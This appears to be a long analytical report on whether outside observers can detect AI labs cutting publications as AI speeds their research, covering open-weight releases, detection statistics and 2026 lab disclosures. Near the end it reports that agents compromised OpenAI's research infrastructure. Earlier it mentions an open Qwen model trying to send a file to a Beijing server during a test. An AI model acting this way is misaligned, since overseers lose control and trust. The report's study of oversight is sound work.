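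**Developer tools** help other people run or adapt models. When Meta opened a model called Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it also released kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) says that developers could retrain the model with the existing tool TorchTitan. Meta reported that some kernels ran almost four times as fast as before, although the whole model ran only 3% faster on one AMD chip. These tools are useful, but rivals can't learn from them how Meta trained the model. Companies release such tools to attract developers, so product managers probably have more say than researchers over their release.

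**Training datasets** would reveal a lot if labs released them, but copyright lawsuits give labs a good legal reason not to. Labs also keep some test data private for ordinary scientific reasons. Amazon (2026), for example, tests its models on tasks from its own businesses and keeps the task data out of training. If Amazon published that data, other companies' models could learn the answers.

Outsiders can use released model weights to measure what a model can do and study its design, but not to reconstruct its data or training. Senior executives generally decide whether to release a major model's weights. At Meta, the model must also meet the thresholds of an internal risk framework.

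Research code is the only one of the four with a good long-term record, and most of that record comes from universities.

### Code sharing at five AI conferences

Coakley and colleagues examined all 56,800 main-track papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each paper and answer questions such as whether it linked to its code. They refined the questions using 400 papers that people had already classified, then checked 160 others by hand. The model's answer about code was right for 93% of those 160.

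Among the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% to 69% over the decade. The share using open data rose from 68% to 91%, but this includes papers that used a well-known public dataset without releasing any data of their own. The study did not check whether the code was complete or the link still worked.

Four of the conferences introduced checklists that asked authors about code and data, and the fifth introduced an optional statement. Code sharing was already rising before then, and the checklists did not clearly speed it up. The exception was hardware reporting at NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences. The share of papers describing their hardware had been growing by under 1 percentage point a year, and grew by almost 12 points a year after the checklist was introduced. A conference can therefore change what labs disclose by adding a question to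 its checklist.

Coakley and colleagues compared papers with at least one industry author to purely academic papers on seven kinds of documentation, at each conference in each year. Industry papers did better in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference consistent with chance. Academic papers shared code at a higher rate in most years at every conference, but industry papers offset this by describing their data and experiments better. At three of the earliest conferences, the two groups' code-sharing rates were close, at 10.9% and 9.9%.

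The share of papers with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, whose code no longer offers a competitive edge. (A falling share need not mean fewer papers, since the five conferences doubled in size between 2020 and 2024.)

If they are right, a lab's code-sharing rate can rise because it has become more secretive. Suppose a lab publishes 60 papers on harmless subjects and shares code for 48 of them, and publishes 40 on its training methods and shares code for 8. If it stops publishing the papers on training methods, its overall rate rises from 56% to 80%. An observer should therefore count the papers with code, which fall from 56 to 48, and sort them by subject, which would show that the lab no longer shares code for its training methods.

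The study can't show whether any frontier lab did this, because it puts a paper by nine professors and one Google engineer in the same category as a paper written entirely at OpenAI, and its data end before AI did much of any lab's research. It is mainly useful here as a warning about the baseline. Code sharing became normal over the decade, so a lab that shared code at a constant rate would have fallen far behind its peers.

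### Who opened their models, and why?

OpenAI moved towards openness in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman had written that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI presented gpt-oss as a way to widen access and get people building on American technology.

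Google has been steadier, releasing small open models called Gemma since February 2024. It says it builds them from the same research as its closed Gemini models. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, a month before the news that DeepMind was holding back papers. Google was giving away models and withholding research at the same time, so an observer who tracked only one would have misjudged how open the company was.

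Amazon released Ergo, its first internally developed open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. It said customers wanted the control to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers also wanted an open model from an American provider. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) notes that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips. Amazon rents out those chips, so it can make money from Ergo even though it gives the model away.

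The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. Moonshot seems to open its models for commercial reasons. When it opened an earlier Kimi model in July 2025, Reuters described the release as an attempt to regain ground in the Chinese market.

Alibaba did the opposite in November, when it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had released the weights of only one earlier Max model. That was the previous one, Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights came out in August and which was the first in the series with open weights, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

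In its announcement, Alibaba promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models but gave no reason for keeping Max closed. It may want to protect its sales of access to Qwen4-Max, which completed the average task for $1.67 in Alibaba's own test, down from $4.43. It may also have become more cautious after the Canadian company Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Secret research acceleration could also explain the decision, but no specific evidence supports this.

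Alibaba also explained that it had redesigned three parts of the model, including attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a text to one another. Deutscher (2026) put these changes in the headline, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*. A rival could have learned more from that description than from the weights of a model with an ordinary design.

Meta has changed course most often. It opened its Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and opened Glimmer, a small model derived from Muse Spark, in August. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, its most capable series, as a closed product. Three days later, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced the release of Muse Spark Open's weights. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026)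 treated this as a reversal. The closed release in April was therefore not a reliable sign that Meta had stopped opening its models for good, since it opened more within six months.

Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance. Kitson also points to a legal motive, since the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that Meta's choice about Muse Wonder's weights would decide how it files in Europe. This is probably a minor motive at most, because Muse Spark Open may be too capable to qualify for the exemption and its licence limits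 commercial use. Still, a change in European law could alter which models a lab opens.

### Did Zuckerberg connect secrecy with self-improvement?

None of these companies gave faster research as its reason. The closest to an exception is Mark Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025. He began by writing that Meta had started to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. Near the end, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

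Zuckerberg did not write that he would no longer release the most powerful systems to the public, or that the systems had improved themselves without human input. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* reported both claims, and its headline put together his two actual statements, which can easily be read as an admission that self-improving AI was a reason for secrecy. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, more cautiously suggested that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

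The letter contains only an indirect link. Zuckerberg took self-improvement as a sign that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was in sight. Nine paragraphs later, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and gave these as the reason to be careful. He did not mention protecting a research lead, and in the same paragraph he argued for sharing the benefits as broadly as possible.

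Zuckerberg was more open about competition in an earnings call the same day, which Meta (2025) transcribed. When an analyst asked whether his views on open source had changed, he said they hadn't particularly, since Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed. But he added that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, so sharing them might mainly help competitors. He raised safety as a separate concern.

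On the same call he described self-improvement as a very important area of research but declined to go into detail. His one example was that teams at Meta had used Llama 4 to build agents that could help improve Facebook's algorithm, and that this was happening "in low volume". That is a more modest use of AI than having a model design its successor.

A company trying to hide research acceleration would be unlikely to mention it in the opening sentence of a public letter. Zuckerberg also had reasons to exaggerate, because Meta was recruiting expensive researchers and planned to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on capital investment that year. The letter is decent evidence that Meta was thinking about self-improvement and open releases together, but weak evidence that self-improvement had led it to change its open releases.

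### An open model can be an old model

Muse Spark Open was already out of date when Meta released it. PyTorch identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published three days before the release, compares the new flagship with Muse Spark 1.3. Meta said it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models", but it kept its own best models closed. OpenAI did much the same in 2025, when it released the closed GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss.

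Amazon's comparison of Ergo with other models shows how large the gap can be. Most of the results are Amazon's own, and a few come from independent leaderboards.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Muse Spark Open (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, professional work | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| DeepSWE, coding | 77.9 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
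| FrontierML, machine learning | 29.6 | 24.5 | 2.3 | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 1.2 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

The open models are about as good as the closed ones on professional work, but far behind on machine learning and very long tasks, which have more to do with automating AI research. Muse Spark Open scores respectably in the first row and close to zero in the last two. A lab could therefore release open models that impress customers while withholding the abilities that speed up its research.

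The table measures the gap to closed models that people can already buy. The gap to the models labs use internally must be at least as large, but outsiders can't measure it.

A lab could hide an acceleration by waiting longer before it opens each model. Suppose it opens its latest model every January, and then its research doubles in speed. The next January it opens a model that is six months old, and the January after that, one that is a year old. Outsiders still see a release every January, and the open models improve at exactly the old rate. After two years, though, the lab's internal model is ahead of the open one by as much progress as the lab used to make in two years.

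This would fail if the lab also had to sell its best models, since customers would notice the larger jumps.

### Fewer errors, fewer events

Releases of model weights are easier to count than papers. It is clear which company released Ergo, and there is no year-long wait for a database to list it. The announcement usually gives a reason, whereas labs almost never explain why they didn't publish a paper.

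Model releases are hard to read as a signal because there are so few of them. Meta released two open Muse models between April and October 2026, and Amazon has released one open model. After the last version of GPT-2 in November 2019, OpenAI released no open language model for nearly six years, during which it turned from a small research lab into the owner of ChatGPT. A gap of a year or two at any of these companies would not be unusual. Counting releases also treats Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, as equal to Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion.

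Each model release also depends on a few executives, who can change their minds for reasons unrelated to research. A lab's papers involve hundreds of separate decisions, so one manager's choice affects the total less, unless the lab changes its rules for everyone. Code falls between the two. Labs release enough research code to count, but the counts have most of the same problems as counts of papers. The number of developer tools could also rise simply because AI has made software easier to write.

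Released weights have the advantage of showing the minimum a lab can do. If a lab opens a model that can do a week of AI research unaided, anyone can download it and confirm that the lab had that ability by the release date. An unexpectedly strong open model can therefore reveal an acceleration that the lab never announced. The lack of such a release is much less informative, because the lab may have nothing better or may prefer to sell access to its best model.

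## How large a fall could an outsider detect, and how soon?

If a lab that normally publishes one paper a month cut its output by 30%, an outsider would need to count its papers for about five years to be reasonably sure of the fall. For the same cut at a lab that normally publishes 15 a month, four months would be enough. Both figures are best cases, because they assume the outsider knows exactly how much the lab would otherwise have published.

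The two rates are roughly those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues credited them with 64 and 969 author-adjusted papers over the 63 months from January 2020 to March 2025, or 1.02 and 15.4 papers a month. The totals are flawed, but they show how much an outsider's ability to detect a fall depends on the number of papers counted.

### What chance alone can do

If a lab's papers come out independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the number in any month follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unrelated events. Its standard deviation, or typical spread, is the square root of its mean. A lab that averages 1 paper a month publishes nothing in 37% of months. A lab that averages 15 has a spread of about 4 and publishes 10 or fewer in about one month in eight. A 30% fall would lower its average to 10.5, so a single low month is weak evidence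 of such a fall.

Counting for longer makes a fall easier to detect because the expected total grows faster than the spread. Over four months the second lab should publish 60 papers, with a spread of under 8.

An observer can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real fall. A test's power is its chance of detecting a fall that has happened. By convention, researchers often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for 80% power.

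These two choices fix how many papers the observer must expect. Call that number μ, and the fall d (0.3 for a 30% fall). To keep false alarms at 5%, the alarm line has to lie 1.645 spreads below μ, at μ − 1.645√μ. If output really has fallen, the count centres on (1 − d)μ instead, with a spread of √((1 − d)μ). For 80% power, the alarm line has to lie 0.842 of these smaller spreads above the new centre. Setting the two positions equal and solving for μ gives

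μ = [(1.645 + 0.842 × √(1 − d)) / d]²

For a 30% fall, √0.7 is 0.837, the top line comes to 2.349, and dividing by 0.3 and squaring gives 61.

| Fall in output | Papers the observer must expect | Wait at OpenAI's rate | Wait at DeepMind's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 597 | 49 years | 3 years |
| 20% | 144 | 12 years | 9 months |
| 30% | 61 | 5 years | 4 months |
| 50% | 20 | 20 months | 6 weeks |

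A fall half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The formula approximates the paper counts with a bell curve, but exact Poisson probabilities agree with it. With 61 papers expected, an observer who raises the alarm at 48 or fewer has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of detecting the assumed fall. A complete stop is much easier to detect, because a lab that normally publishes one paper a month has only a 5% chance of publishing none in a given three-month period.

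Author-adjusted counts only approximate a Poisson process, because they add up fractions of papers. The five companies in the data contributed to about 2,540 papers, which the adjustment reduces to 1,527, so their average share of a paper was about 60%. A total made up of these partial shares varies less than an equal total of whole papers. If OpenAI's share were always 60%, the five-year wait would fall to about three years. Its real share varies from paper to paper, so the wait would fall by somewhat less.

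### Adding up the shortfalls

The calculation so far assumes that the observer knows when to start counting, but nobody announces when a lab goes quiet. Engineers who monitor factories have the same problem, and one of their standard tools is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains how it works.

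Every month, the observer subtracts the lab's count from a reference value and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. The observer raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The reference value lies between the normal rate and the lower rate the observer wants to detect, so the total tends to fall back to zero in normal times and climb during a run of low months.

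For Poisson counts, the best reference value is the difference between the two rates divided by the difference between their natural logarithms, which is 12.6 for a fall from 15 to 10.5. The invented example below uses a rounded value of 12.5 and a threshold of 9, and the lab's output falls in month 4.

| Month | Papers | 12.5 minus papers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | −3.5 | 0 |
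| 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 14 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 13 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 9 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.5 | 10.5 (alarm) |

An observer who judged each month separately would have noticed nothing, because at a 5% false-alarm rate a single month would raise an alarm only if it had 8 papers or fewer. The chart also gives an estimate of when the change began, which is the month after the total was last zero, here month 4.

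Statisticians judge such charts by their average run length, which *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) defines as the mean number of plotted points until the first alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. A standard approximation in Bourazas's lecture, adapted to Poisson counts, suggests that a threshold of about 9 gives one false alarm a decade at DeepMind's rate and catches a 30% fall in about five months on average. At the same false alarm rate, a chart of OpenAI's papers would take more than two years to catch a fall of that size. A chart of a steady lab would have nearly a one in five chance of a false alarm in two years, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a real fall.

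### When papers come in batches

A lab's papers don't come out independently of one another. The lab may release several alongside a new model, or finish several for the same conference deadline. This makes the count overdispersed, meaning that it varies more than a Poisson count would. If papers always came out in batches of three, with the batches at random times, the variance would be three times the mean. The observer would in effect be counting batches, and would have to wait three times as long to detect the same fall, which would be a year at DeepMind's rate and 15 years at OpenAI's.

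Public health agencies have long faced this problem because disease cases also cluster. The methods in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), a guide to outbreak detection software, typically estimate the ratio of variance to mean from past data and set the alarm threshold accordingly. This makes real outbreaks somewhat harder to detect. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested 21 methods on simulated weekly case counts. A Poisson method meant to raise false alarms in 0.5% of weeks did so in 3.3%, and caught 68% of outbreaks. A similar method that allowed for overdispersion reduced false alarms to 0.7%, but caught only 45% of outbreaks.

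The four versions of the CUSUM chart in the study detected 77% to 84% of outbreaks, but raised an alarm in 40% to 44% of the weeks without an outbreak. Bédubourg and Le Strat mostly used default settings, and they warn that performance depends heavily on the settings. An observer of AI labs would have to tune a chart on each lab's own history, which for OpenAI includes very few papers.

The overdispersion at any particular lab is unknown, and arXiv as a whole is a poor guide to it. Contaldi found that monthly arXiv submissions scattered by about 5% around their trend between 2010 and 2022. arXiv received about 10,000 submissions a month in the middle of that period, and chance alone would scatter a count that large by only 1%, so the variance was around 24 times the Poisson level. But 5% of 15 papers is less than one paper, so the things that move all of arXiv a little, such as holidays,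 hardly affect one lab's count, which depends much more on the lab's own habits.

Busy months may also cluster together. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to raise a false alarm every 200 points on average raised one every 38 points when each point carried over half of the previous one's deviation from normal. The usual remedy is to model the carry-over and chart only the model's prediction errors.

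### A baseline that won't stay still

A larger count reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a wrong baseline. In Contaldi's figures for cs.CL, arXiv's category for research on language, the number of papers grew by 44% a year from January 2022 to November 2025. Over the next ten months, growth slowed to about 19% a year, which left the count 21% below the earlier trend. An outsider who expected that trend to continue could have mistaken the slowdown for secrecy.

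A frontier lab's baseline is at least as uncertain, since it depends on hiring, reorganisations and changes of topic. If the observer's estimate of the normal rate is typically off by 10%, detecting a 30% fall at DeepMind's rate takes 13 months instead of 4. With the usual error rates, an observer cannot reliably detect a fall smaller than about 2.5 times the uncertainty in the baseline, however long they wait. In this example, that limit is 25%.

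Even if OpenAI's normal output stayed constant, the smallest detectable fall in its paper count would be about 31%, because an average based on 64 papers is uncertain by about an eighth (1 divided by √64). The whole five-year record would therefore barely be enough to establish normal output, and not enough to detect a 30% fall.

A baseline that uses only recent months stays current, but it can hide a gradual fall because it falls too. If a lab's output shrinks by 2% a month, it is down by more than a fifth after a year, yet each month is only about 7% below the average of the previous six. For this reason, one method that European health agencies use leaves the latest 26 weeks out of its baseline, according to *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*. Doing the same for a lab means relying on older data, from a time when the company may have been rather different.

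Seasonal variation is easier to handle. Submissions bunch around conference deadlines, so an observer should compare each May with earlier Mays, not with April. Contaldi's model adjusts for the calendar month and for the number of weekdays in it, which varies from 20 to 23. But a lab that publishes a dozen papers a year provides too little data to estimate 12 monthly adjustments.

Watching many labs also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an observer follows five labs and counts papers, code, conference talks and blog posts at each, which makes 20 series. If each series has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. To bring that back to about 5%, the observer has to cut the chance for each series to 0.25%, which moves the alarm threshold from 1.645 to 2.807 standard deviations below the expected count.

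| Conditions for detecting a 30% fall | Papers the observer must expect | OpenAI's rate | DeepMind's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 61 | 5 years | 4 months |
| Papers come in batches of three | 184 | 15 years | 12 months |
| Baseline uncertain by 10% | 200 | 16 years | 13 months |
| 20 series watched at once | 137 | 11 years | 9 months |

These problems can easily occur together. If the baseline is uncertain by 10% and an outsider watches 20 series, the smallest fall they could reliably detect rises to about 36%, so they could not reliably detect a 30% fall at either lab, however long they waited.

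### Waiting for the papers already in the queue

Publication lag can delay the fall, depending on its cause. If managers forbid a lab to release finished papers, its output drops at once. But if researchers stop writing papers because they now spend their days directing AI agents, the papers they have finished keep coming out for months. If the lag averages six months, an outsider would need roughly ten months, instead of four, to detect a 30% fall in DeepMind's count under ideal conditions.

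Lags can also make changes appear where none happened. In early 2026 some physicists noticed an apparent surge in revisions of arXiv papers, and an AI-generated analysis suggested that authors were using AI to write them. Fowlie (2026) simulated a field in which nothing changed: authors posted about 250 papers a month and replaced each with a revised version about six months later. Dating every paper by its latest version produces a surge in the newest month, because that month contains both its revisions and all the new papers not yet revised. An observer of labs should therefore date each paper by its first version.

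### Comparing a lab with its neighbours

An observer can remove shocks that affect everyone, such as a database falling behind in recording papers, by measuring how the lab's output changed relative to a comparison group's. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Contaldi used it to separate the surge of 2026 from the longer boom in AI research. Computer science papers exceeded their trend by 5.5% and all other papers exceeded theirs by 17.1%, so the difference of 11.6 percentage points estimates the part of the surge specific to fields outside computer science.

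The comparison adds noise, because the group's count also varies by chance. The six universities that Strauss and colleagues tracked published about 57 author-adjusted papers a month in total. With them as the comparison group, detecting a 30% fall at DeepMind takes about 80 expected papers instead of 61, which adds only about a month to the wait. Microsoft published only about 6 papers a month, so using it as the comparison instead would lengthen the wait to 16 months.

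The method relies on the group showing what would have happened to the lab otherwise, and there are several ways for this to fail.

- Universities may respond to AI differently. If AI tools raised their output by 17% and a lab's output stayed level, the lab would seem to have fallen by about 15%.
- Another lab is more similar, but it may be automating its research and growing more secretive too. If all the labs go quiet together, comparing them with one another cancels out the very thing the observer is looking for.
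- A shock can affect the two sides unequally, as database gaps and arXiv's submission cap probably do.

An observer can partly check the first and third of these by seeing whether the lab's output and the group's rose and fell together in earlier years. The second is harder to check, because the labs' past behaviour is weak evidence of whether they will all become secretive at once. Universities are probably the better comparison for catching database errors, and other labs for allowing for changes in the industry, so it makes sense to use both and to worry if they give different results.

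### Would the alarm come in time?

Eth and Davidson's model of a software-only intelligence explosion suggests how quickly an outsider would need to detect a fall. In their example of ever-shorter training runs, the whole series takes eight months. Under ideal conditions, the smallest fall an observer could reliably detect in that time is about 22% for DeepMind's publication rate and about 70% for OpenAI's. If OpenAI's papers came in batches of three, even eight months without a paper would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

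A six-month lag would leave only two of those eight months for observation. At DeepMind's publication rate, an observer could reliably detect a fall in that time only if it were about 40% or larger. A slower acceleration, spread over several years, would leave enough time to count DeepMind's papers, but the baseline could also drift over that period.

The observer could get an earlier warning by accepting more false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 20% instead of 5%, a 30% fall takes under two months to detect at DeepMind's rate and a little over two years at OpenAI's. That may be sensible if an alarm only leads someone to ask the lab questions or look for other evidence, as Kvasnikov did when the uranium papers stopped.

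Even a slow test could finish in time if the lab restricted publication well before its research sped up, but the observer would then have detected only a change in publication policy.

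## Did published output fall in 2026, when labs reported faster research?

The paper counts discussed so far don't show whether published output fell in 2026, because they end before then. Strauss and colleagues' data end in March 2025. Anthropic estimates that eleven months later, in February 2026, Claude still led under 1% of the company's AI R&D. Maganur and Kejriwal's figures run to the end of 2025, but they combine all companies.

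The year is still a useful test of the signal. Outside observers usually can't find out whether a lab that publishes less has sped up its research, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported faster research and published measurements. Both kept releasing mathematical results, safety findings and studies of how people use AI, but revealed much less about how they trained their models.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

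In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this was speeding up its work. One internal experiment used difficult moments from real research sessions, when someone had to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

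Anthropic published the 26% estimate in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, but did none of it fully autonomously.

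The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. Suppose a grader scores each task for AI involvement and labels it "AI-led" at 70 out of 100. If a quarter of the tasks rise from 65 to 75, the AI-led share rises by 25 percentage points, although AI's part in each of those tasks grew only a little. In addition, the actual grader was one of Anthropic's own models.

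According to Infobae, Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company also said that its average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked less than the humans. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them on average than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the available computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers were asking one another for help less often, and one team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what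 the agents wrote.

In November OpenAI published a second post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

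### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence that research itself sped up comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

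METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

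Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The assessment also shows a lab disclosing an acceleration while withholding research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore learned that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast, but did not see most of the reasons for believing it.

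### Why did code grow so much more than progress?

Code volume, task completion and research pace are different things. An engineer who can produce code with almost no effort will write a lot that would not have been worth writing before. A post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because so much of it would have little value. People also have to check the code, and The Decoder reports that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

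A task success rate depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If they give agents harder work as the agents improve, the rate can stay level while the agents become much more useful. Completing 46% of a set of tasks also doesn't mean doing 46% of the research. OpenAI's September figures covered only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents did poorly at research with no well-defined task, but it doesn't settle whether this will slow progress. A lab could automate nearly all the short tasks and still need people to decide what to try next.

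Working backwards from METR's estimate shows how much faster researchers would have to work to double a lab's progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply three times as much growth as before for total growth to double. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty.

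Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour. To make software improve 2 to 3 times as fast, AI would therefore have to multiply research labour by 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes even more labour, and Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times.

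| What grew at Anthropic | By how much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day | Over 45 times | 2024 |
| Staff's informal estimate of their own speedup | About 12 times | Working without internal models |
| Research labour, estimated by Cotra | About 10 times | Human labour alone |
| Rate of progress on the capabilities index | 1.9 times | The rate before October 2025 |

The estimate for labour depends on how much extra computing power went into experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from the computing power used for experiments. In the model Tadepalli borrows, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental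 computing power to the power 0.45. If software improved 2.5 times as fast with no extra chips for experiments, labour would have to grow about fivefold. If those chips doubled, a threefold increase would be enough. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below half.

The last row of the table is the most useful for predicting published output. If Anthropic's findings increased in line with its progress, they roughly doubled, and its output would stay level if it released half as large a share of them. Someone who based their prediction on the growth in code would expect many more papers and would suspect secrecy when they didn't appear.

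### What did the labs publish?

According to its list of posts, OpenAI's safety publications in 2026 included an account of new safeguards for its most capable systems and findings from a security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also published results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including the Navier–Stokes proof. In June, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) presented an economic research paper, and in November its *Science at the Frontier* examined how more than 1,800 scientists used ChatGPT.

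Anthropic published a risk report in August, two accounts of its own automation, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In June, Anthropic (2026) also released an edition of its Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, that had more detailed data than earlier editions.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better algorithms, had made one of the basic calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

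These examples show that labs were still publishing, but not whether output rose or fell, because a list of notable publications leaves out the ordinary papers that make up most of the total. The examples fit the expected shift towards discoveries, safety and reports on what models can do, but they are only weak evidence of faster research, since that shift began before AI did much of the research.

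Sorting a lab's posts by subject would be difficult because the lab's own tags can be misleading. OpenAI tags its September post on research acceleration as both "Publication" and "Safety", although most of it reports measurements of how much more the company's researchers get done. It files *How agents are transforming work*, which presents a research paper, under "Company". A count of posts tagged "Publication" would therefore include the first post but miss the second.

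Even a complete count might not show whether Anthropic's output fell. Anthropic had 62 author-adjusted papers in the data to March 2025, or about one a month. At that rate, it would publish about six papers in the six months when Claude's share of AI-led work rose from under 1% to 26%. With the usual error rates, an observer could reliably detect only a fall of more than 80%. Anthropic may well publish more now, which would make smaller falls detectable, but then the old rate would be the wrong baseline.

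OpenAI's paper count would also be hard to interpret because security problems disrupted its research. In July the company found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers made up about 85% of the loss by moving to other models. If OpenAI published fewer papers a few months later, these disruptions or arXiv's new submission cap could be the cause.

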